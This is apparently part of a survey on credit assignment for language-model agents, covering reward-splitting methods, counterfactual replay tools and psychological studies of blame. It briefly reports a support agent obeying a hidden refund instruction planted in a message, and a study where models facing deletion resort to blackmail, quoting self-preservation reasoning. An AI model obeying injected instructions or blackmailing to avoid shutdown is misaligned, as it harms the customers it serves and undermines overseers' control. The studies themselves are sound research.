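| Mesnard and colleagues, all luck known | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 | −0.5, −0.5, 0 |

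(The two hindsight rows show the ratio minus 1, multiplied by the reward. They are zero for the failed run because its reward is 0.)

In the original task, every method in the table gives a working first fetch the same average credit over many runs, equal to its advantage of 0.2. The methods differ in how much noise they add to training, which their designers were trying to reduce. The credit a method assigns in a single run is a by-product of that effort.

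These methods are also "counterfactual" in different senses. Schulte and Poupart distinguish "What if I had taken a shot?" from "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" An agent can answer the first question from experience, by checking how often shots succeed in that situation. It needs a causal model to answer the second, because that question holds fixed the luck of the actual occasion. Meulemans and colleagues use COCOA, despite its name, to answer the first kind of question, and they leave the second to future work. Mesnard and colleagues come closer to the second, but they hold fixed only the luck that their summary captures.

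### Dividing a preference score

In training on human preferences, the return is usually a reward model's score for a finished response. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide this score using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculations. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages the weights in the last layer and sets

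token's reward = β × (attention weight × score) + (1 − β) × (score, at the end only).

β is a setting between 0 and 1. The reward model calculates the weights anyway, so the method costs almost nothing. Chan and colleagues found that it made training faster and more stable. However, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. If people like an answer despite one false statement, the false statement still gets positive credit, and it gets more if the reward model paid more attention to it.

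Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use changes in the score instead. They apply the reward model to the response as it stood after each token:

token's reward = score up to this token − score up to the previous token.

In RED's example, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the answer begins with "Yes". "Yes" gets the largest reward because it raises the score most. Other tokens can get negative rewards. The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The Shapley method SCAR averages over many combinations of phrases, whereas RED considers only the order in which the model wrote the tokens.

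RED resembles RUDDER with a reward model as its ready-made predictor, but reward models are trained to score finished responses, not to forecast how unfinished ones will turn out. In our task, a judge who saw only the two fetches would have no answer to approve, so the scores after each step would be 0, 0 and 1. Step 3 would then get all the credit, whereas an accurate forecast would have given 0.2 to step 1.

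*RED* reports that its method did better than standard training in question-answering tests with three base models. ABC did worse than standard PPO, perhaps because attention weights don't show what determined the score. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and Chan and colleagues found benefits from ABC in their own three tests.

### Comparing runs step by step

Training a critic alongside a language-model agent takes a lot of compute, so many recent methods compare runs instead. Zhang counts 56 credit assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents.

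GRPO compares whole runs. GiGPO, a 2025 method described in *AdaStep* (2026), also compares individual steps. If several runs of a task pass through the same state, GiGPO compares the returns that followed from there. In a large group of attempts at our task, the average return is 0.6 from the start and 0.8 once a fetch has worked. Before scaling and discounting, the step signals in a successful run are therefore 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the same as with a critic and λ = 1. In *AdaStep*'s experiments, GiGPO discounts rewards by 5% per step, which gives more credit to steps on a quick route. A success three steps away counts for 0.86, and one ten steps away counts for 0.60.

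This works only if different runs reach the same states. That is plausible in the two usual tests, ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). But an agent that edits code or searches the live web may never see exactly the same state twice.

Newer methods try to extract more information from each comparison. *TRCA* (2026) groups states with the same meaning even if their wording differs, and scores each step against a rubric. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to find similar states. The risk is that two states look alike but differ in a way that matters, such as whether the agent has already saved its work.

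*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how often each action led from one state to another across a group of runs, then calculates the value of every state from these counts. A step can therefore get credit based on runs that never visited its state. The paper proves that changing the policy in the direction of these credits doesn't lower the success rate, but the proof applies only to the small model of the task that the method builds from the recorded runs.

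It is hard to say which method is best, partly because papers test trained agents under different conditions. WebShop runs can last 30 steps in *AdaStep*, but only 15 in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The latter also trains only one model of each size and tests it three times on ALFWorld, so the reported spread doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. *TRCA* reports that without training on the task, GPT-4o completes 48.0% of ALFWorld tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3%, though both models are now old.

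GRPO already assigns some credit to individual steps, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) show in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. When several runs begin with identical text, their training signals combine on the shared part, which has the same effect as scoring that part by the average result of the runs that contain it. If working steps always produced identical text in our task, the credits before scaling would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Each is the value after the step minus the value at the start, so the credit for step 2 includes the credit for step 1. Sullivan and Koller also found that the number of runs sharing a passage distorts the signal, and that correcting this roughly doubled the speed of training on reasoning tasks.

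Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from a model that has already had reinforcement learning:

score = β × log [P(action, after training) / P(action, before training)].

They prove that this score equals the advantage if the trained model is the best possible one for its reward, given a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. In tests on five benchmarks, the score outperformed reward models trained specifically to judge responses or steps. However, it depends only on the action and what came before it, so a step gets the same score whether the run succeeded or failed. The score therefore can't show that a step caused the outcome, though it may show that the step was wise. If the original training reinforced useless steps, they will get higher scores too.

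### Many splits preserve the best policy

Several of these methods come with a proof that they don't change which policy is best. One common condition is potential-based shaping, which allows us to add the following reward at each step:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel over a run, so the total extra reward is Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is always 0 at the end, this total is the same for every run from the same start, and no policy gains an advantage over another.

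This condition allows some absurd splits. In our task, let Φ be 10 just after a second fetch that worked, and 0 at all other times. Step 2, the redundant fetch, then gets +10, and step 3, the essential calculation, gets 1 − 10 = −9. The total is still 1 and the best policy is still the same.

Return equivalence allows even more splits, because it requires only that every policy keep the same expected total. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share of the return, and another that learns step rewards that sum as closely as possible to it. In our task, if each learned reward depends only on whether that step went right, the best fit treats the two fetches equally. Relative to an average run, the three working steps get 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15. The fit predicts a return of 1.15 for a perfect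 run, because adding up separate step rewards can't account for one fetch making the other unnecessary.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, since even a poor redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged. But it also means that these proofs, like SCAR's, are not evidence that a method has found the causes. A split that follows the causes may help an agent learn faster, but only experiments can show whether it does.

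The guarantees also have limits in practice. With a discount of 5% per step, a reward at the end of a 50-step run has only about 8% of its full value when measured from the first step, so moving it earlier makes it count for much more. RUDDER's experiments avoid this by not discounting rewards.

Another problem arises when an early step's reward depends on what happens later. Suppose we wait until a run has succeeded and then assign the whole reward to step 1. The total is correct, but standard algorithms credit a step only with rewards from that step onwards, so they would learn nothing about steps 2 and 3. RUDDER and RED avoid this because their rewards depend only on what has happened so far. ABC doesn't, because each token's share depends on the score of the finished response. Chan and colleagues' proof includes that score in the potential, although the text so far doesn't determine it.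 Their mixed reward keeps the total the same, but a token near the end gets no credit for raising the rewards of the tokens before it.

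## How can one find out what would have happened without a step?

All the methods so far compare an actual run with one that never happened. In the population-density task, we can work out the second run because we wrote the equations. Nobody has such equations for a real agent, so a developer has to estimate what would have happened, either from records of past runs or by running the agent again.

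### Why records don't settle the question

Suppose an agent emails a clerk to ask for a town's population. Past runs show that clerks answer half of its formal emails and half of its friendly ones. This time the agent wrote formally and got no answer. Would a friendly email have worked? At least three accounts fit the records:

- Clerks answer any email if they are at work, and half the time they are away. A friendly email would have failed too.
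- Half of all clerks answer only formal emails, and the other half answer only friendly ones. A friendly email would certainly have worked.
- A clerk's response to one kind of email is unrelated to how they would have responded to the other. A friendly email would have had a 50% chance.

The formal tone might therefore have been a but-for cause of the failure, or it might have made no difference. If each clerk gets only one email, more runs won't settle which, because no record shows the same clerk's response both with and without the formal tone.

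Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that this problem remains even if we know the exact probability of every result of every action. To choose between the models that fit, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If the actual result was i, another action could have led to result j only if

p′(j) / p(j) > p′(i) / p(i),

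where p is the probability of a result under the actual action and p′ is its probability under the other one. In other words, the other action must favour j more than it favours i. A friendly email doesn't change either probability, so the clerk still wouldn't have answered.

Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It gives each possible result j a random bonus g(j), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and selects the result with the highest value of log p(j) + g(j). We answer a counterfactual question by keeping bonuses that fit what happened and replacing p with p′. When there are only two possible results, the action with the higher success rate works in every case where the other would have worked.

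The main alternative is to assume independent noise, as in the third account of the clerks. Li, Lee and Bareinboim's replay rule does this whenever the state or action has changed. The table shows the chance that a friendly email would have worked, given that the formal one failed:

| Friendly emails that clerks answer | Gumbel-max | Independent noise | All models that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
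| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 |

In the second row, 50 of every 100 formal emails fail, compared with 10 of every 100 friendly ones. Under Gumbel-max, 40 of the 50 failed formal emails would therefore have succeeded with a friendly tone.

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that one can't use data to choose between Gumbel-max and the alternatives. They defend it because some alternatives imply strange counterfactuals, such as the result changing to one that the new action makes less likely. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Gumbel-max to analyse their card games, so their figures on how often definitions of causation disagree depend partly on this assumption.

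A more cautious approach is to report the whole range of possible answers. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, show how to find the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model allows. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so they approximate it by random sampling. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends such bounds to sequences of decisions whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. As the table shows, the range is narrow when one action is much better than the other, but it can be too wide to be informative when they are equally good.

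A counterfactual can also be wrong because the model of the environment is wrong. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and hid their glucose levels from the model. In 10% of the cases, according to the model, a patient who died would probably have lived under a new treatment policy, even though that policy was worse than the original. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

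### What to put in the step's place

Rerunning the agent avoids some of these assumptions. If a developer can restore the environment exactly and it contains no randomness, the developer doesn't have to guess how it would have responded. The agent still behaves randomly, so the developer has to continue the run several times and count the successes. This gives a success rate from that point on, which is not quite the same as what would have happened on this occasion with the same random draws.

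The developer also has to decide what replaces the step. There are three common choices: a fresh draw from the same agent, a corrected action, or nothing at all. They lead to different verdicts on the failed version of our task, in which both fetches went wrong but the arithmetic was right. The table gives the chance of success after we replace one step:

| Replacement | Other steps kept: steps 1, 2, 3 | Later steps rerun: steps 1, 2, 3 |
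|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| Corrected action | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| Deletion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |

If we correct one failed fetch and keep everything else, that fetch looks fully responsible, and the same is true of the other. If we delete a failed fetch instead, it doesn't look responsible at all, because a missing fetch helps no more than a failed one. If we replace it with a fresh draw, it looks partly responsible, because the agent's fetches work only half the time.

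Replacing a step with a corrected one shows whether a better agent could have made the run succeed from that point. Drawing the step again from the same agent shows whether the agent was unlucky there, which resembles the comparison used in training. Deleting the step shows whether the agent needed it, which is more useful for finding wasted steps in a successful run than for explaining a failure.

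### Redrawing a step and everything after it

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that reruns an agent from a chosen step. A developer can redraw the agent's action, force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. In the basic test, the software keeps all the earlier steps, redraws the action at the chosen step and lets the agent finish. It repeats this to measure how far the rate of bad outcomes falls.

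This test confounds a step's own effect with the effect of redrawing the steps after it. In the table, redrawing step 1 makes the run succeed 60% of the time and redrawing step 2 only 40%, although both fetches failed in the same way. Step 1 scores higher because redrawing it also gives the agent another try at step 2. Even an early step with no influence on the outcome can therefore look important.

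Shah's point-of-commitment rule deals with this by assigning blame to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to refund an order, decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the steps after the decision doesn't prevent the refund, so the rule assigns blame to the decision and not the step that carried it out.

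In our failed run, the rule names step 2, the agent's last chance to get a figure, and gives no blame to step 1, which failed in the same way. The verdict can also depend on how many reruns the developer does. Suppose that redrawing the final step of some other failed run would make it succeed one time in 50. With ten reruns, the developer would usually see no successes and the rule would name an earlier step, but with several thousand, the developer would detect the effect and the rule would name the final step.

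Subtracting each success rate from the one before it would remove the confound without discarding step 1. The success rate just before each step is the agent's value at that point, so the differences are the losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 that ordinary reinforcement learning assigns. Rerunning can therefore replace a critic, but it takes much more computation.

Shah's software also estimates Shapley values. Shah tested this on an artificial task in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The software gave these steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. That exact value implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, so the exact shares are 0.455 each. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, which add up to far more than the total.

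The test confirms that the software calculates Shapley values correctly, but not that they are the right measure of a step's contribution. Shah's demonstrations also use imitation tools.

### Correcting a step

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) test whether a small edit to a step would have made a failed run succeed. A language model proposes edits, usually three, and the step scores 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. Bonagiri and colleagues found a successful repair for 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

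Since one success is enough, a step's score can only rise as K grows. If each edit has a 30% chance of rescuing the run, the step has a 30% chance of scoring 1 after one attempt and a 66% chance after three independent attempts.

The score also depends on what information the editor has. In our failed run, an editor given the true population could write it into the calculation, and the third step would then count as a cause of the failure even though it was correct. Bonagiri and colleagues show their editor the right answer but tell it not to use the answer directly. When they withheld the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on web search and by 6 on medical browsing, but rose by 6.4 on programming. So on web search, at least, many of the steps counted as causes were ones the editor could repair only when it was shown the answer.

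In the programming tasks, a computer reran the edited code, but in the browsing tasks a language model predicted whether the edited run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 predicted repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks by hand and judged about 91% and 86% to be correct.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a single decisive error, defined as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. A language model that is also given the true solution proposes a corrected action for the first step and reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a correction works.

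In our failed run, rerunning with step 1 corrected succeeds 80% of the time, so step 1 usually gets all the blame. If the calculation goes wrong in that rerun, the analyser moves on and may blame step 2 instead. Under this rule the blame goes to the first fetch that could have saved the run, rather than the last as under Shah's rule.

Zhang and colleagues also create failures by corrupting a random step of a successful run and rerunning the later steps. If the new run fails, they label the corrupted step as the decisive error. This label can be wrong when the later steps are random. If we corrupt step 1 of our original run and rerun the later steps, the run fails 60% of the time. In one-sixth of those failures, the second fetch works and only the calculation goes wrong, but step 1 is still labeled as the decisive error.

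Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, guard against such luck with a placebo. They restore the exact state before a step, replace the action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action:

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

The placebo, which replays the original action, matters even when an agent fails consistently. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures from which the agent rarely recovered when they restarted it before its first irreversible action. But when they replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one case, the agent failed all five reruns with a different refund that a model proposed at step 42, but succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

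In our failed run, a corrected fetch leads to success 80% of the time. Replaying the failed first fetch leaves a 40% chance, because the second might work, but replaying the failed second fetch leaves none. Here is how the four methods treat the run if edits to step 3 can't supply the missing figure:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay, success after a redraw | 0.6 | 0.4 (named) | 0 |
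| CausalFlow, score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AgenTracer, chance of getting the label | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| ReplayRCA, causal repair | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

All four assign no blame to the correct calculation, but each divides the blame for two identical failures differently. Canale and Soulis state that a successful repair need not identify the root cause. For example, if an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can repair the result.

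### Deleted text that comes back

Language models also reason in text before they answer, and that text can be divided into steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied ten difficult mathematics problems, with one right and one wrong attempt at each. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that began with a new sentence in its place, then compared the final answers. They resampled everything after the sentence in both sets, which avoids the confound in Shah's test. They also ignored new sentences with nearly the same meaning as the original, since these reveal little about what would happen without it.

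Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had the largest effects. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, sentences containing calculations mattered most. These results are compatible because a calculation may supply the answer even when an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that when a sentence is removed, models often express the same idea again later. An agent might similarly retry a fetch that we deleted. The paper therefore measures a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times one has to resample before its content stops reappearing. It then measures the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the content never returns.

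Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company plans to wipe an AI system, and the system learns that the responsible executive is having an affair. In each of four models' reasoning, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. A person reading the text might well have attributed the blackmail to the sentences about survival. Macar and colleagues caution that the text may not reflect everything happening inside the model.

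Keeping only the continuations in which a deleted idea never returns can introduce its own bias. If we delete a failed fetch, the agent is less likely to try it again when another source works straight away. The continuations we keep would therefore succeed unusually often, making the deleted fetch look more harmful than it was.

Macar and colleagues also compared sentences the model might have written at that point with sentences from elsewhere. Handwritten sentences intended to discourage blackmail and sentences borrowed from other models had little effect. Sentences that the same model produced in context had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A method that inserts corrections might therefore make a step seem unimportant only because the agent ignored an edit that didn't fit. This risk is probably smaller for actions, since an agent can't easily ignore a file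 that has changed.

### What the answers cost

Even with a complete causal model, finding causes is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) reviews the results for the older Halpern–Pearl definitions. Under the first, checking whether something is a cause is NP-complete if every variable has two values, as it is for single events under the modified definition. In both cases, a suitable contingency is quick to verify but may be hard to find. If variables can have more values, the problem under the first definition is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, where even verifying a contingency can require a search. Under the 2005 definition, it is complete for D₂ᵖ, the class of problems that require a yes answer to one Σ₂ᵖ question and a no answer to another.

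Finding the degree of responsibility takes a little more work, because we need the smallest number of changes. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* shows that with two-valued variables, the number of NP questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. With 100 variables, we can ask whether 50 changes are enough, then try 25 if they are or 75 if they aren't, and so on. This takes about seven questions, though each may be very slow to answer.

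Those results assume we have the equations, so testing a single change takes little computation. Without equations, every test requires a rerun. The reasoning in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence means generating more than 14,000 for one attempt at one problem. Using fewer makes the estimates unreliable. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five continuations and 5 points with 100.

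*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a way to avoid reruns by predicting which steps a replay would show to have a large effect. On kinds of runs that were new to it, the predictor reached a recall of 0.93 with five suggestions per run. However, the method has not yet been extended to replays with random results, which need the most repetition.

Recording the steps can also make an agent less accurate. CausalFlow requires an agent to label each step and state which earlier steps it used. On a set of school mathematics problems, agents working this way got 75.0% right on the first attempt, compared with 88.1% for agents that reasoned freely.

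Many real actions can't be repeated safely. Testing which step caused a refund, for example, could mean sending the customer 100 more. Canale and Soulis use a simulated shop whose state they can restore exactly. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, instead record the responses of models and tools. They restart the system, feed it the recorded responses up to the chosen step, and then let it run live. The live run can still repeat real actions, so they too need to reset or isolate anything outside the system that the agent might change.

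Models also don't reliably produce the same output from the same input. Developers can set a model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the most probable token every time. Shah explains that the outputs of hosted models still vary because small rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests. Luan and colleagues tested 536 failed runs at temperature zero. Complete reruns reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time, and reruns with a recorded beginning did so 81% of the time. A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the replaced step caused the failure.

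Finally, someone or something has to judge each rerun. A user who rejected one answer won't rate hundreds of alternatives, so a model usually has to predict what the user would have thought, and its errors affect the credit the step gets. Shah recommends using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement when the result has to be trustworthy. But human feedback is less necessary when a fixed rule can recognise success.

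## What do people's judgements of responsibility follow?

Philosophers usually test definitions of causation against their own intuitions about short stories. Psychologists have instead asked ordinary people how responsible each member of a group was for a result, and compared the answers with what the definitions imply. A user who rates an agent's work makes a similar judgement, so these experiments suggest what the rating might reflect.

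### Close to making a difference

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, ran the first test of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Each of 69 participants played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In each round, the participant had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participant then saw every player's error and the team's result, and rated each player's responsibility for it from 0 to 10. Different participants played under different rules:

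- The team won if the four errors added up to 6 or less.
- The team won if nobody's error was greater than 2.
- The team won if at least one player was exactly right.

Suppose a team loses if any player's error exceeds 2, and its four players are off by 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under the but-for test, nobody is responsible for the loss, because the error of 4 and the error of 3 were each enough to cause it. Chockler and Halpern's formula assigns a responsibility of 1/2 to each of the two players who made those errors and 0 to the others. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also tried a simple matching rule, in which a player's responsibility for a loss equals the player's error.

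The formula had a median correlation of 0.61 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the matching rule. It was the best predictor for 52 participants, and the matching rule was best for the other 17. But people also cared about accuracy for its own sake. They blamed a player who was off by 4 more than one who was off by 3, even when both had missed the limit.

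All the players had the same role in these games, so participants might simply have split the blame among everyone who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, used a team that needed A or B to succeed, and also both C and D. This is the population-density task with a second essential step, where A and B are the fetches. They asked two groups of students how much A was to blame for a loss:

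| Who succeeded | A's degree of responsibility | A's blame, 83 students (seven-point scale) | A's blame, 61 students (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

A got less blame when B succeeded, as the formula predicts. If people only split the blame, it wouldn't matter whether B or C succeeded, since three players failed either way. The formula also predicts that C's success alone would increase A's blame, but it didn't do so significantly.

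The stricter definitions of causation do not easily account for the blame that A received when B succeeded. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition and Halpern's modified definition, A's failure isn't part of a cause of that loss, because B had already done what A failed to do. The figure of 1/4 comes from supposing that B failed too, which only the 2001 definition allows. Participants may have been blaming A for a poor performance rather than for the loss, in which case they were answering a question about correctness.

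### Critical before, decisive after

When all four players failed, both groups of students blamed C and D more than A and B, although each player's degree of responsibility is 1/3. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) explains this by adding a second factor, criticality, which is how important a player looks before anyone has acted.

They asked 40 people online to rate how critical a player was in teams with different structures, and then how responsible the player was for various results. The ratings of criticality closely followed a simple rule, with a correlation of 0.97. A player whose success is necessary gets 1, and if any one of k players would be enough, each gets 1/k. A formula that also works with probabilities gives nearly the same answers:

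criticality = 1 − P(success if the player fails) / P(success if the player succeeds).

In the population-density task, the chance of success is 0.4 if a given fetch fails and 0.8 if it works, so each fetch has a criticality of 0.5. The calculation has a criticality of 1.

Shared failures provided the strongest evidence for the new factor. If four players all fail when any one of them could have won the game, each player's degree of responsibility is 1. If the team needed all four to succeed, each player's degree is 1/4. Yet participants held a player more responsible in the second situation, where the player had been essential.

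Criticality alone doesn't explain the ratings either. In one set of games, the player was always essential but the other players' results varied. The player's average responsibility rating for the loss was 48 out of 100 when two other changes were needed to make the player decisive, 58 when one was needed, and 82 or more when none was needed.

Lagnado and colleagues therefore combined the two factors:

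responsibility = constant + w × criticality + (1 − w) × degree of responsibility,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The combination had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.67 for criticality alone and 0.77 for the degree alone. Criticality combined with the plain but-for test did almost as well, at 0.89, so most of the improvement came from adding criticality and not from the more elaborate account of causation. But the but-for test can't explain why a player who made no difference still got 48.

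Under Chockler and Halpern's formula alone, a working fetch in our task gets 0.5 credit and a failed one gets 1 blame. With equal weights and a constant of 0, the figures are 0.5 and 0.75. People who judge this way aren't obviously mistaken. They are combining two questions, what made the difference and whom the team was relying on.

### When contributions come in order

The players in these games acted independently, whereas an agent can see the results of its earlier steps. Spellman (1997) proposed in *Crediting Causality* that people judge each event in a sequence by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Four experiments with college students supported the proposal. This change in probability is essentially the value difference that reinforcement learning uses, so the steps of our original run would get credits of 0.2, 0 and 0.2.

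Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) illustrate the idea in *Attributing Responsibility* with an older experiment. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and both win $1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. When asked who would blame the other more, 92% of participants said Jones would. Jones's toss left the chance of winning at 50%, while Cooper's reduced it to zero. Chockler and Halpern's formula doesn't predict this asymmetry, because the loss depends equally on both tosses. Blaming Cooper more is a mistake, since nobody controls a fair coin, but the blame does fall on the toss that removed the chance of winning.

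An experiment with imaginary athletes supports this account only in part. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), *When contributions make a difference*, 41 participants judged teams of three athletes who performed one after another, each scoring from 0 to 10. A team needed 15 points to qualify for the Olympics, so its result was sometimes certain before the third athlete began. In those cases, when all three athletes had the same score, the third got about 2 points less blame for a loss, or 2.8 points less credit for a win, than the other two. The differences were much smaller when the result was still open.

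Spellman's account predicts this discount, but not two other findings. Participants gave the third athlete more credit and less blame for a high score even when it couldn't affect the result. When another 78 participants learned that the athletes didn't know each other's scores, the discount disappeared in teams with equal scores, although the probabilities hadn't changed. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest extending the account to include whether a performance would have mattered in other situations that could easily have arisen. An athlete who knows that the team has already lost may not be trying, so a low score is weaker evidence of the athlete's ability.

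If people judge agents in the same way, they will give less credit to a second fetch when the agent already has the figure, but equal credit to two fetches it launched together. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition of causation also distinguishes these cases. The distinction is easier to justify as a judgement of the agent's choices, because an agent that already has the figure has less reason to fetch it again.

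Preemption is a different problem for Spellman's account. Suppose Sarah puts lethal poison in Bill's beer, but Jack shoots Bill dead before it takes effect. The poison had already made Bill's death almost certain, so the shot barely changed its probability. But in a similar story, participants rated the later event as the more important cause. The Halpern–Pearl definitions match people's judgements here because they let us hold fixed the fact that the poison never took effect.

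### Unusual events and recent ones

People's judgements also depend on what normally happens. Medical Xpress (2020) describes findings about a committee that votes on funding for Carl. If Carl needs two people's votes and gets both, participants give more credit to the vote that was less likely, but if one vote would have been enough, they give more credit to the one that was more likely.

The psychologist Tadeg Quillien explains both results with one model. In it, people imagine many ways events could have gone, and credit an event according to how strongly it correlates with the outcome across these possibilities. An example from UC Santa Barbara is a forest fire. Oxygen is always present but forests rarely burn, so oxygen correlates only weakly with fires, whereas a lit match correlates strongly.

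To see how this works, suppose one fetch works 90% of the time and another 50%, and both work. The table shows how strongly each fetch's success correlates with success overall, and how much each would raise the chance of success if it came first:

| Measure | Both fetches necessary | Either fetch enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 90% fetch | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Correlation, 50% fetch | 0.90 | 0.23 |
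| Rise in chance of success, 90% fetch | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rise in chance of success, 50% fetch | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The correlations reproduce the pattern in the votes. The rise in the chance of success is also larger for the less likely event when both are necessary, but it is the same for both events when either is enough. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality also fails to distinguish the two votes when one is enough, because showing that either vote mattered requires imagining both people voting no, and that situation is equally abnormal whichever vote we are testing. Participants who favour the likelier vote seem to be identifying what usually produces success, which isn't necessarily what mattered more on this occasion.

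The same model explains why people often favour the latest event. For example, they tend to say that the last basket won a basketball game, not the first. But when either of two events would have been enough, they tend to favour the earlier one. The model's explanation is that people more readily imagine a recent event going differently, so the earlier event behaves like the 90% fetch and the later one like the 50% fetch. As in the table, the correlation is then higher for the later event when both are necessary, and for the earlier event when either is enough.

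Assigning credit by value differences can also favour later steps. If a task has three necessary steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.125 to 0.25, 0.5 and 1 as each step succeeds, so the last step gets the most credit. A redundant second fetch gets none. A preference for late steps is therefore not always a bias, but it is one if people favour a step only because they remember it better.

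In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne tested whether a model based on imagined alternatives could explain existing data on people's causal judgements. In the story people judged, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package arrives. The original experimenters varied the order of these actions. The best-fitting version of the model held the first action fixed as it happened 92% of the time, the second 71% and the third 17%. Actions that weren't held fixed could be imagined either as they happened or differently. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the average ratings, against 0.81 for a model that gave recent events a bonus. Only the imagined-alternatives model identified people's preferred cause in all four orders.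 Still, four versions of one story are a small test, and the model's advantage in predictive accuracy over the bonus model was only about one and a half times the standard error.

### Luck, skill and effort

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew at the time. In a story that Gerstenberg and Lagnado adapt from an earlier experiment, Bill orders one of a restaurant's two meals for Suzy, not knowing that she is allergic to wine. The meal he orders contains wine, and she dies. Most participants thought Bill's choice played a larger causal role when the other meal was safe than when it also contained wine.

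The but-for test predicts this judgement, which is reasonable as a claim about causation. It would be wrong as a judgement of Bill's decision, because he had the same information in both restaurants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness avoids this error by using probabilities from before the outcome, so it conflicts with people's ratings whenever those ratings depend on luck.

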